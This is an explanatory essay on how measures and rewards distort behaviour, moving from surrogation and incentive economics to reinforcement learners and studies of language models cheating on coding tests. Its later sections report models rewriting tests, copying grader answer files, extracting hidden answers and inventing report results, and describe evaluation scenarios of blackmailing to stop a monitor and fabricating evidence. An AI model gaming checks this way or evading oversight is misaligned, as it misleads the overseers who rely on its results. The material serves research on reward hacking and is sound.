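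MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* defends measurement against such criticism and argues that the best strategies increasingly have the best metrics. A defender can add that people at Wells Fargo chose the targets and the penalties for missing them, and kept both after warnings. Calling this a confusion about measurement may excuse them too easily. Managers who had nothing to gain from cross-selling would provide better evidence of surrogation. If they too approved of a product that raised the figure but annoyed customers, self-interest would be unlikely to explain it.

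### Two tasks and one bonus

Economists explained how a sensible bonus can do damage long before anyone studied surrogation. Prendergast (1999), in *Paying for performance*, warned companies that incentive contracts can lead employees to do things that benefit themselves and harm the firm. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model in 1991. In it, a bonus can do damage without any confusion or fraud when a job consists of several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

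Consider a bank clerk who divides her day between selling accounts and advising existing customers. The bank can count the accounts, at one per hour of selling, but cannot tell how good her advice is. She likes both kinds of work and would do some of each on a fixed salary. Let *s* be her hours of selling, *a* her hours of advising and *b* her bonus for each account. She chooses her hours to maximise

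6s + 6a + bs − ½(s² + a² + sa)

Each hour of either task gives her satisfaction worth £6. The last part is the burden of the work, which grows faster as the day gets longer. Because it includes *sa*, an hour of selling also makes her more tired when she advises. She adds hours to each task until one more is no longer worth the burden:

selling: 6 + b = s + ½a

advising: 6 = a + ½s

Solving these together gives s = 4 + 4b/3 and a = 4 − 2b/3. Suppose an hour of selling is worth £10 to the bank and an hour of advice is worth £30, because customers who get good advice stay for years. The last column of the table is the clerk's satisfaction plus the bank's gain, minus the burden of her work. It leaves out the bonus, which only moves money from the bank to the clerk.

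| Bonus per account | Hours selling | Hours advising | Value to the bank before bonuses | Total value to bank and clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 4 | 4 | £160 | £184.00 |
| £1.50 | 6 | 3 | £150 | £172.50 |
| £3.00 | 8 | 2 | £140 | £158.00 |

With a bonus of £3, the clerk sells twice as many accounts and works ten hours instead of eight. A manager who looked at the sales figures and time sheets would be delighted, but the bank is £20 worse off even before it pays her £24 in bonuses. Every account is genuine, and the clerk knows that her advice is worth more to the bank than her sales. She enjoys advising as much as ever, since the £6 has not changed. The bonus has crowded out the time she spends advising, but a researcher who recorded only how much she advised could wrongly conclude that it had crowded out her motive.

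Holmström and Milgrom derive the bonus that gives the most total value. In this example it is

b = (value of selling − ½ × value of advice) / (1 + allowance for risk)

The ½ is the advice lost for each additional hour of selling. The allowance for risk is larger when luck affects sales more and when the clerk dislikes uncertain pay more. With these values the top line is 10 − 15, which is negative. The bank would therefore ideally charge her for selling, and if it can't, it should pay no bonus. If an hour of selling were worth £20, the top line would be 5 and some bonus would be worthwhile. Weak incentives can therefore be a deliberate and correct choice in a job with hard-to-measure duties, even when a strong bonus would raise the measured result.

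The model also suggests remedies other than abandoning the bonus. The bank could have one clerk sell and another advise, so that a bonus for selling would not take time away from advising. Bartel, Cardiff-Hicks and Shaw (2013), in *Compensation Matters*, studied an international law firm that moved away from strong individual incentives to reward leadership as well. Team leaders then spent more hours on work that they could not bill to clients and passed more billable work to their teams. The model predicts this shift, although the firm may have changed other things along with its pay plan.

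Employers can also choose people whose own preferences offset the gap in measurement. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider companies that pursue both financial returns and social impact, and measure the first much better than the second. They show that a manager biased towards the goal that is harder to measure may be a better choice than one who weighs the two as investors do, which is the kind of manager companies are usually advised to appoint. In the bank, a clerk who got £7.50 of satisfaction from an hour of advising and £4.50 from an hour of selling would advise for seven hours and sell for one, without any bonus, and produce £220 of value. Such a clerk is hard to identify, because applicants who learn what the bank is looking for have a reason to say they love advising.

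A bonus on one part of the work can also improve the whole if the other parts need little effort. According to an abstract from the American Accounting Association (2026), Shanming Liu and Jasmijn Bol tested this in a preregistered experiment on people writing creative proposals with an AI system. Some earned rewards for novelty and others for overall quality. Raters judged the proposals written for novelty more original and better overall, and no less clear or feasible. Liu and Bol had expected this, because the system could supply clarity and feasibility while novelty still needed human effort. In the model's terms, participants gave up little by neglecting the unrewarded parts.

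### When people differ in their ability to game a measure

The bank may use its sales figures to decide whom to promote, as well as to motivate staff. In "Muddled Information" (2019), Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik study how informative a score is about people who know what depends on it. Their main result is that raising the stakes makes the score less informative if people differ in their ability to game it.

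A simple version uses two independent traits, each following a bell curve. The observer wants to know the first, η, which is the score a person would get if nothing depended on it. The second, γ, is how easily she can inflate her score. She loses e²/2γ by inflating it by *e* points, so she loses less if her γ is high. The stakes, *S*, are what she gains when the observer's estimate of η rises by one point.

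Suppose the observer raises his estimate by *w* for each additional point of score. An additional point is then worth S × w to her. She inflates her score until one more point costs as much as it gains her, which happens when e/γ = Sw, so

score = η + Swγ

The observer understands this and sets *w* to the share of the variation in scores that comes from η. If *r* is the spread of γ divided by the spread of η, that share is

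w = 1/(1 + r²S²w²)

The share also measures how informative the score is. With *r* = 1, the equation becomes *w* + *S*²*w*³ = 1. If *S* rises, *w* must fall to keep the left side equal to 1.

| Stakes, S | Share of variation due to the real trait, w | Points of inflation for a person with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 30 | 10% | 3 |

The observer loses this information because he can't tell a capable person from one who is good at looking capable. Inflation alone would not cause the loss. If everyone had the same γ, then r would be zero and *w* would stay at 1. All scores would rise by the same amount, and the observer could subtract it.

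The formula has the same form as the weight on generosity in Bénabou and Tirole's image model, 1/(1 + θ²y²), with differences in gaming ability in place of differences in love of money. The fee *y* corresponds to Sw, the reward for one more point. But a blood service sets its fee directly, while Sw depends partly on how much the observer trusts the score. As that trust falls, so does the reward for gaming, which slows the loss of information. At high stakes, Sw grows only as roughly the cube root of *S*, as the image motive did with publicity.

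An observer who has surrogated removes this brake. If he takes each point at face value, *w* in the employee's calculation stays at 1 and she inflates her score by Sγ. The real trait then accounts for 1/(1 + S²) of the variation in scores. That is 20 per cent at stakes of 2 and about 1 per cent at stakes of 10, compared with 50 and 20 per cent when he discounts properly. Managers who confuse a measure with its target could therefore make the measure less accurate, even if all their employees understand the difference.

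Gaming ability can depend on honesty as well as skill. People who dislike lying find each false point more unpleasant to add, so their γ is lower. If bank employees vary widely in honesty, a sales ranking with promotion at stake will partly rank them by how little they mind cheating. This may have happened at Wells Fargo, though nobody can estimate *r* from the published figures.

The result depends on how the two traits are related. If capable people are also better at gaming, a high score is better evidence of ability than the table suggests. The result also points to remedies that don't require lower stakes. Free exam coaching could make results more informative, even if it raised every score, because pupils would differ less in how well they know the exam's tricks. Keeping a scoring formula secret may help if it makes gaming hard for everyone, but not if a few people find out the formula.

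### Taking over a score as one's own value

The clerk and the examination candidate want a score for what it can bring them, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people who come to want the score itself. He calls this "value capture" in a 2024 paper of that name. A person begins with values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape. She then enters a setting, such as a workplace or a social network, that offers her a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate her reasoning about what to do. For example, someone might buy a step counter to improve her health and end up caring about steps, or join Twitter to talk with people and end up writing whatever gets the most likes.

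Value capture changes what a person wants, whereas surrogation changes what she believes about the measure. A hotel manager who surrogates still wants satisfied guests but is mistaken about what the survey score shows. If a colleague shows her that the chocolates raised the score and pleased nobody, she should turn her attention back to the mattresses. The same evidence would not sway a manager whose values had been captured, because she now wants the score itself. Similarly, the step counter's owner may know that swimming would do her more good but still walk, because swimming adds no steps.

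Nguyen's main objection to this is that someone else has chosen the measure. People normally adjust their values as they live with them. A person whose idea of a good career is making her miserable can revise that idea, but she cannot revise a ranking or an app's scoring system. Institutions also design such scores for their own purposes. They need numbers that mean the same thing in every office, so they leave out whatever takes local knowledge to appreciate. Nguyen draws on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools after a magazine began to rank them. Applicants who might once have asked what kind of legal education they wanted could now aim for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

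Critics can fairly reply that people often benefit from adopting a simplified goal set by someone else. A target of 10,000 steps can get someone out of the house when a vague wish to be healthier might not. Nguyen himself admires games, in which players pursue an arbitrary goal wholeheartedly and drop it when the game ends. A score may do little harm if its user can drop it as easily, so the worry is mostly about scores that keep affecting people at work and in their social lives.

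A captured value may also be no less a person's own than the one it replaced. People take most of their values from parents, religions and friends, and these sources simplify values too. Nguyen can answer that a tradition, unlike a number, usually leaves room for interpretation, but this makes capture a matter of degree. Someone who prefers a clear aim to a subtle one may even endorse the exchange after thinking it over, and then it is hard to say what has gone wrong.

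A further difficulty is that Nguyen supports his case more with examples and argument than with experiments. An academic who chases citations may have come to value them for themselves, or may only want a permanent job. Researchers could try to tell which by adapting Deci's method for measuring interest in puzzles. Once academics had secure posts and full salaries, researchers could offer them a choice between a paper that would collect citations and one that they consider more important. Those who had chased citations only to get a permanent job should choose the important paper. Those who had surrogated should switch to it once they saw good evidence that citations and importance diverge in their field. If some still preferred the citations, with no reward attached and no mistake about what citations show, value capture would be the best remaining explanation, provided that researchers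 could rule out a wish to impress colleagues.

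## Reinforcement learners that pursue a bonus or a score

In value capture, a score replaces values that a person already had. A basic reinforcement learner has no earlier values to replace, because training only adjusts its policy to raise a number. Part of that number may be a bonus that the learner computes for itself, and the rest comes from outside. Either part can lead the learner away from what its designers wanted.

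### A bonus for surprises

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained programs, called agents, to navigate a simulated maze of nine rooms. An agent could move forwards, turn left or right, or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room farthest from its start, and 0 for everything else. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, so every policy they tried scored zero and the algorithm had no basis for ranking them.

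Programmers deal with this problem by adding an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the learning program computes itself, such as one for novelty. When Burda and colleagues added an intrinsic reward, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

Their bonus depends on a second part of the program, a model that predicts what the agent will see next. At each step the model receives the current picture and the agent's action, and predicts a short list of numbers that summarises the next picture. The program then compares this prediction with the real summary:

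bonus = (distance between the predicted summary and the real one)²

If the model predicts (2, 5) and the real summary is (2, 3), the bonus is 4. The model learns from the same steps, so its errors shrink in places the agent has visited often, and unfamiliar places then earn larger bonuses. Other programs count visits and give a bonus for places the agent has rarely seen. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Latyshev and Panov (2023), also describes bonuses for how much a model has recently improved and for how much several models disagree.

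Burda and colleagues then removed the outside reward and trained agents on 48 Atari video games using the bonus alone. They used the games' points only to measure how well the agents played. With one kind of picture summary, the agents outscored a random agent in 75 per cent of the games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each missing brick makes the pattern less familiar, so an agent that seeks surprises also collects points. Losing the last life brings back the complete wall, which the model can predict easily, so the agents learned to stay alive.

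Burda and colleagues suggest that training agents on the bonus works because designers build games to reward exploration. In a few games, though, these agents did worse than agents that acted at random.

### The noisy television

Prediction error is a proxy for how much the agent has left to learn. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) explains that the proxy fails where events are random, because learning cannot remove the error. In the standard example, an agent in front of a television that shows random images keeps earning the bonus without learning anything useful.

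Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

A short calculation shows why an agent might stay. Most reinforcement learners value a reward less the later it comes, multiplying it by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a goal worth 1 that is ten steps away is now worth

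0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A television that earns a bonus of 0.2 at every step for ever is worth

0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95² + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 4

The agent therefore maximizes the combined reward by staying in front of the television, even if it has already found the goal and could return to it. An endless bonus of only 0.03 a step would be worth as much as reaching the goal.

A bonus that fades does much less harm. Suppose it starts at 0.2 and halves at each step because the model is learning. Each step of delay reduces the goal's value of 0.60 by 5 per cent, or about 0.03. The agent gains by staying for the first three steps, which earn 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, but should then leave for the goal because the fourth would earn only 0.025.

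Programmers could also make the whole bonus smaller, but it would then help less in finding the goal. Most attempted solutions have changed what the bonus measures. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered the problem as early as 1991 and proposed rewarding a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) tried to make the model predict only things that the agent's actions can affect. An agent trained this way should ignore a television that flickers by itself, but not one it controls with a remote, because its own actions then cause the random changes.

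Researchers still use the problem to test new bonuses. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a grid of 900 cells. Half of them each show 200 new random binary digits at every visit. The best possible prediction for each digit is one half, so the error in those cells cannot reliably fall below about 7.07, however long the model trains.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide a learner towards a goal is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state *s* of the environment a potential, φ(*s*), which says how promising it is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives

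γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and loses by moving back. If we add up these bonuses over an endless route, with later ones discounted, each potential gained at one step cancels against the same potential lost at the next. Only −φ of the starting state remains. This total is the same for every route, so it can't make a worse route look better.

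Suppose a designer mistakenly gives the television a potential of 4 and everywhere else 0. Walking up to the television earns 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. Each further step in front of it earns 0.95 × 4 − 4 = −0.2. If the agent stays forever, these losses total −3.8 after discounting back to the step when it walked up. The agent therefore gains nothing overall by staying, and going to the goal remains the best policy.

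Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy the best one in some environment. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that a learner with potential-based bonuses updates in the same way as a learner that receives no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. A potential-based bonus therefore has the same effect as a change to the starting estimates, which experience can correct, whereas the television's bonus keeps rewarding the learner for watching.

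A curiosity bonus lacks the guarantee because it is not a difference between two potentials. The program rewards the agent for a surprise and never subtracts that reward later. The size of a surprise also depends on all the data the model has already been trained on, while the potentials in the 1999 proof depend only on the current state.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended the method to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. They measure the value of information by how much it helps the agent earn the task's own reward, so watching a random television has no value. If such a potential has an upper limit and never falls, a bonus based on it eventually leaves the best policy almost unchanged. In one of their examples, only one of 100 levers earns a reward, and the potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. Once the agent has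 tried them all, the potential stops growing and can no longer distract it.

They also compared three bonuses in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car starts in a valley and loses a point at every step until it reaches a flag. To build up enough speed, the car must first climb the opposite slope. A plain bonus for distance from the valley floor got the car farther uphill early in training, but the car eventually learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as a potential removed the harm but did not help the car learn. The car reached the flag sooner only when the potential was based on the greatest distance it had reached so far in training. The guarantee therefore makes a bonus safe but not necessarily useful, and a designer still has to find a good potential.

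### When the outside reward can be hacked

Potential-based shaping protects the task's own reward from the bonus, but it doesn't help if the task's reward is a poor measure of what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe some early failures of this kind. In a 2016 example, a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. In another, a robot held its hand between the camera and an object, which caused the reward model to wrongly classify the object as grasped.

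Skalse and colleagues then ask when such a failure is possible. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ would raise the measured score and make the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally important to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores more than cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are not hackable even though the score ignores the kitchen, because a higher-scoring choice of rooms never leaves fewer rooms clean than a lower-scoring one.

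The proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic on half of all days earns an average of 0.5 points. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns none, although the owner gets twice as much cleaning. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same score. With a finite list of policies, a less trivial safe proxy always exists.

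The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because hackability means only that training could go wrong. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, even though training is very unlikely to find that policy and then abandon it for one that cleans the dishes.

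*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a developer would worry about. The proxy must first be reasonable, meaning it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary starting policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. The choice of starting policy therefore matters a great deal, because exploiting the proxy does not count as hacking if the starting policy did just as badly on the true reward.

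### How often language models cheat on tests

Measuring reward hacking requires a task whose true reward researchers can calculate. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an arithmetic game. A language model receives some numbers and must combine them, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It can edit two files, one with the problem and one with the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. An attempt counts as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

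Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight small models by reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to cheat. One of these, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on about 60 per cent of problems by changing the target to match a sum it could do.

The researchers then took models that had not cheated and trained them to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement began. The solutions came from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these, or fewer than 200, had passed because o4-mini cheated. After imitation and reinforcement, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96 per cent of problems, almost always by rewriting the test so that it would pass. When the researchers repeated the training without the cheating examples, the model hardly cheated and solved about 78 per cent of the problems. This is good evidence that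 these few examples caused the cheating in that model. Other models were less affected, and Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated even after training on the same examples.

Like Khalifa and colleagues, many developers select training examples by keeping whatever passes the test. This filter cannot remove successful cheating, because successful cheating also passes the test.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on longer jobs, such as cleaning data and searching computer logs. Each job had an honest solution, but Thaman also left shortcuts of the kind found in ordinary test set-ups. One job was to pick out certain records from a large log, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. Thaman graded whether an answer was correct separately from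 how the model obtained it, so a run could be both correct and a hack. The table gives the share of runs with a detected hack for six of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly. The detected rate of cheating rose for all 13 models, as we would expect if cheating becomes more likely when honest work takes longer. A detected rate of zero on easy tasks is therefore only weak evidence that a model won't cheat on hard ones.

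DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training was reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples. The large gap in cheating between them suggests that reinforcement learning encourages it, but their training differed in other ways too. Thaman's detection rules could also miss unanticipated tricks, and the newest of these models dates from 2025.

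Thaman protected the grading files, moved other files out of the models' reach and checked each step. These simple precautions cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The models still completed 82.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 83.2 per cent before, so they had rarely needed the shortcuts to succeed.

### One model with three scores

Cheating can also make it hard to say how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

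METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
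| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, solves it honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester ignores those attempts and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. None of these rates clearly measures the model's ability. The 30 per cent figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the four honestly had it tried. The 50 per cent figure is too high if the model cheated mainly when it was stuck. In METR's case, excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

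METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also warns that a future model that shows less misconduct might only be better at avoiding detection. In that case, a fall in detected cheating could be as misleading as a rise in the score.

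### Where the likeness to people fails

Latyshev and Panov trace intrinsic reward to the psychology of motivation, but in a program it is a bonus added to the task's reward, with a formula and weight that a programmer chooses. The learning algorithm treats a reward of 0.2 for surprise the same as 0.2 from the task. The bonus is therefore closer to an external reward for exploring than to a child's pleasure in drawing.

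Rewarding a basic learner for a task therefore cannot reduce its interest in the way psychologists describe. The reward may draw it away from exploring, but the formula for the bonus stays the same. A program could still produce something like Deci's result with the puzzles. While it is rewarded for puzzles, it practises them more, so its model predicts them better and the bonus for them shrinks. Once the reward stops, the program may continue for a while because of its earlier training, then spend less time on puzzles than a program that was never rewarded. An observer could mistake this for the overjustification effect, but it results from the extra practice and involves no inference about why the program did the puzzles. The difference should vanish if both programs have had the same practice.

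A basic learner also has no self-image to protect, and its reward contains nothing like diagnostic utility. A programmer could add a term that rises when the program's record suggests a good trait, but the learners described here have no such term. Surrogation doesn't apply either, because a program that receives only the measure has no separate idea of the target for the measure to replace.

Reward hacking is more like the parcel-splitting at the food bank, and even more like the charity that closed its lowest-scoring branches, which raised its count without anyone deciding to cheat. Training likewise strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well. Khalifa and colleagues make a similar point about their models: "No hidden agenda is required — only a loophole."

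Language models complicate the comparison because they can give reasons for what they do. Among the models in Thaman's study that displayed their reasoning, 72 per cent of hacks came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical. One model invented plausible results for a report, citing a lack of time. People who cheat a little make similar excuses, perhaps to keep thinking of themselves as honest. But a model trained on human writing could produce the same words without having a self-image to protect, and its written reasoning may not describe what led to the hack.

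## Language models trained on tests that can be cheated

A language model that learns to cheat on coding tests might go on cheating only on coding tests, or it might also start to deceive or threaten people in situations that have nothing to do with code. In the second case, rewarding the cheating would have made the model behave like a different kind of agent. Which outcome occurs seems to depend partly on what the training prompts say about the cheating.

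### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Researchers call the wider change emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* how Jan Betley and others discovered it in 2025. They trained a model to imitate examples of insecure code written without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

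In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied the same change in reinforcement learning. To replicate an experiment by Anthropic, they built an open environment of 103 coding problems with tests that require wrong answers. If a test passes only when 2 + 2 comes out as 5, for example, a correct program fails it. The prompt described two ways to pass anyway. A program could stop and report success before any test ran, or recognise the test's inputs and return the answers needed to pass.

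The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in five runs per condition. Models that learned to cheat eventually cheated on nearly every problem. That rate is weak evidence of how tempting the cheats were, since honest work earned no reward.

Jose and Stastny then gave each model ten misalignment scores from 0 to 1 and averaged them. Eight scores came from another AI system, which put the model through 101 scenarios and graded it on traits such as unprompted deception. In the ninth test, the model learned that its operators would soon install a monitor that could detect misalignment, and it had information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation. In the tenth, the model was a trading assistant that would gain influence if a human colleague were caught breaking the rules, and it could fabricate the evidence.

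Misalignment rose only a little in the five runs that learned to cheat. They scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across all ten tests, compared with about 0.24 for the original Llama, which scored close to zero on the blackmail test. Without that test, cheating raised the average from 0.265 to 0.298. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that critics have called tests of this kind unrealistic.

Another attempt to reproduce the change had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found that their four models cheated consistently, but misalignment did not appear reliably across models or runs. They released their code and models. The post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes their experiment and, judging by its title, reports a similar finding.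 Learning to cheat can make a model behave worse elsewhere, but it does not always do so.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

In other runs, Jose and Stastny added a few lines to the training prompt. In one version, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. In the other, they asked it to cheat whenever it could, to help the developers find faults, and added, "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

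Two groups introduced this technique, called inoculation prompting, in 2025, in papers with the same main title. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes it for training by imitation. The training data are pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a request and *y* is an answer that shows both a useful skill and an unwanted behaviour. The researcher replaces *x* with *x′*, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves *y* unchanged. Users later send requests without that instruction. Wichers and colleagues tried this in four settings.

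| Model and task | Unwanted behaviour in the training answers | Instruction added during training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B, writing code | Passing only the test shown | Write code that works only on that test | More correct programs and less cheating |
| Llama 3 8B, scoring restaurant reviews | Giving high scores to any review that mentions ambience | Score those reviews higher | Best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
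| Gemma 2B, arithmetic | Always agreeing with the user | Treat the user's answer as correct | Most such instructions reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| Qwen 2 7B, replying to Reddit posts | Harassing the other person | Write a mean reply | Four of five instructions reduced harassment |

In the main coding experiment, every training answer was a cheat. But after training with two of the four instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often than before. Wichers and colleagues think the model could still learn from the cheating answers how to follow instructions and write valid code.

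Small changes in wording could spoil the effect. In the arithmetic task, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than one to "respond as if" it was. Anyone using the method therefore has to test the exact wording.

In a simpler demonstration, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

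They also tried to prevent the emergent misalignment caused by three separate sets of training examples, which showed insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced later misalignment in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they had learned, such as writing insecure code, even without the instruction.

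### An outside reason for the act

In the nursery-school experiment on overjustification, children who had drawn for a promised certificate later drew less, perhaps because the certificate had given them an outside reason for drawing. Inoculation prompting follows a similar pattern. The model cheats whether or not the prompt permits it, but if the prompt supplies a reason, the cheating seems to affect its later behavior less. This is useful to a developer, who wants the cheating to have no lasting effect, though a teacher would regret the children's loss of interest in drawing.

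This is only an analogy. Tan and colleagues suggest something similar, that a model picks up malign intent from its training examples and becomes worse in general unless an instruction "explains away" the intent. Betley and others had offered a similar explanation for an earlier result, in which models that learned the same insecure code did not seem to become broadly misaligned if the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither suggestion requires a model to draw conclusions about itself from its past conduct, as people do in self-perception theory.

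Tan and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't mention reasons at all. Training changes a model more when an answer surprises it. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability *p*, and English is the only alternative. Training by imitation then raises the score behind the Spanish answer in proportion to

1 − p

If the model gives Spanish a probability *p* of 1 per cent, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises *p* to 90 per cent, the push falls to 0.10. Training then changes the model much less, so less carries over to requests without the instruction.

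The surprise account fits several results. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and compared this with how well it inoculated the model. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations inoculated the model only after it had learned them.

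The "malicious, evil assistant" instruction prevented the broad misalignment, which also favours surprise over an innocent excuse as the explanation. The instruction gives no acceptable reason for writing insecure code and, if anything, blames the assistant's character. If playing an assigned role counted as an outside reason, almost any instruction would count as one too.

A result with Qwen 2 fits poorly with the surprise account. None of the coding instructions made this model cheat before training, so they should have done little to make the cheating less surprising, yet they still inoculated the model. Wichers and colleagues think the model did not follow the instructions because it had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Perhaps it learned to follow them early in the training, and they began to work then.

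The analogy also fits some experiments better than others. In Wichers and colleagues' coding task, the model later cheated less, just as the children later drew less. Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code and lost only the wider misconduct, which is more like children continuing to draw without coming to think of themselves as artists.

An experiment closer to the nursery-school one would put the permission after the cheating answer in each training example, just as the children got the surprise certificate after drawing. The permission would probably have no effect, because a language model predicts text in order and the permission would come too late to make the answer less surprising. That result would match the children's, but it wouldn't show that the model reasons about motives.

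### Documents that approve of cheating

If a permissive prompt prevents misalignment, teaching a model beforehand that cheating is acceptable might too. Jose and Stastny tested this with about 56,000 invented articles, reports and other documents describing a world in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix faults. They trained Llama on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text, then ran the same reinforcement learning on the faulty tests.

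The model's answers suggested that it had accepted the message. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, kept to that view when another model argued against it, and rated examples of its own cheating more positively than the original Llama did. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than any score from the five runs without documents. None of the other 125 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five gives as large a gap in that direction.

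Some of this misalignment was there before the model learned to cheat. The documents alone raised its score on the blackmail test from about 0 to about 0.9, and Jose and Stastny cannot fully explain why. The next table therefore leaves that test out.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | After training with the loopholes closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | not given |
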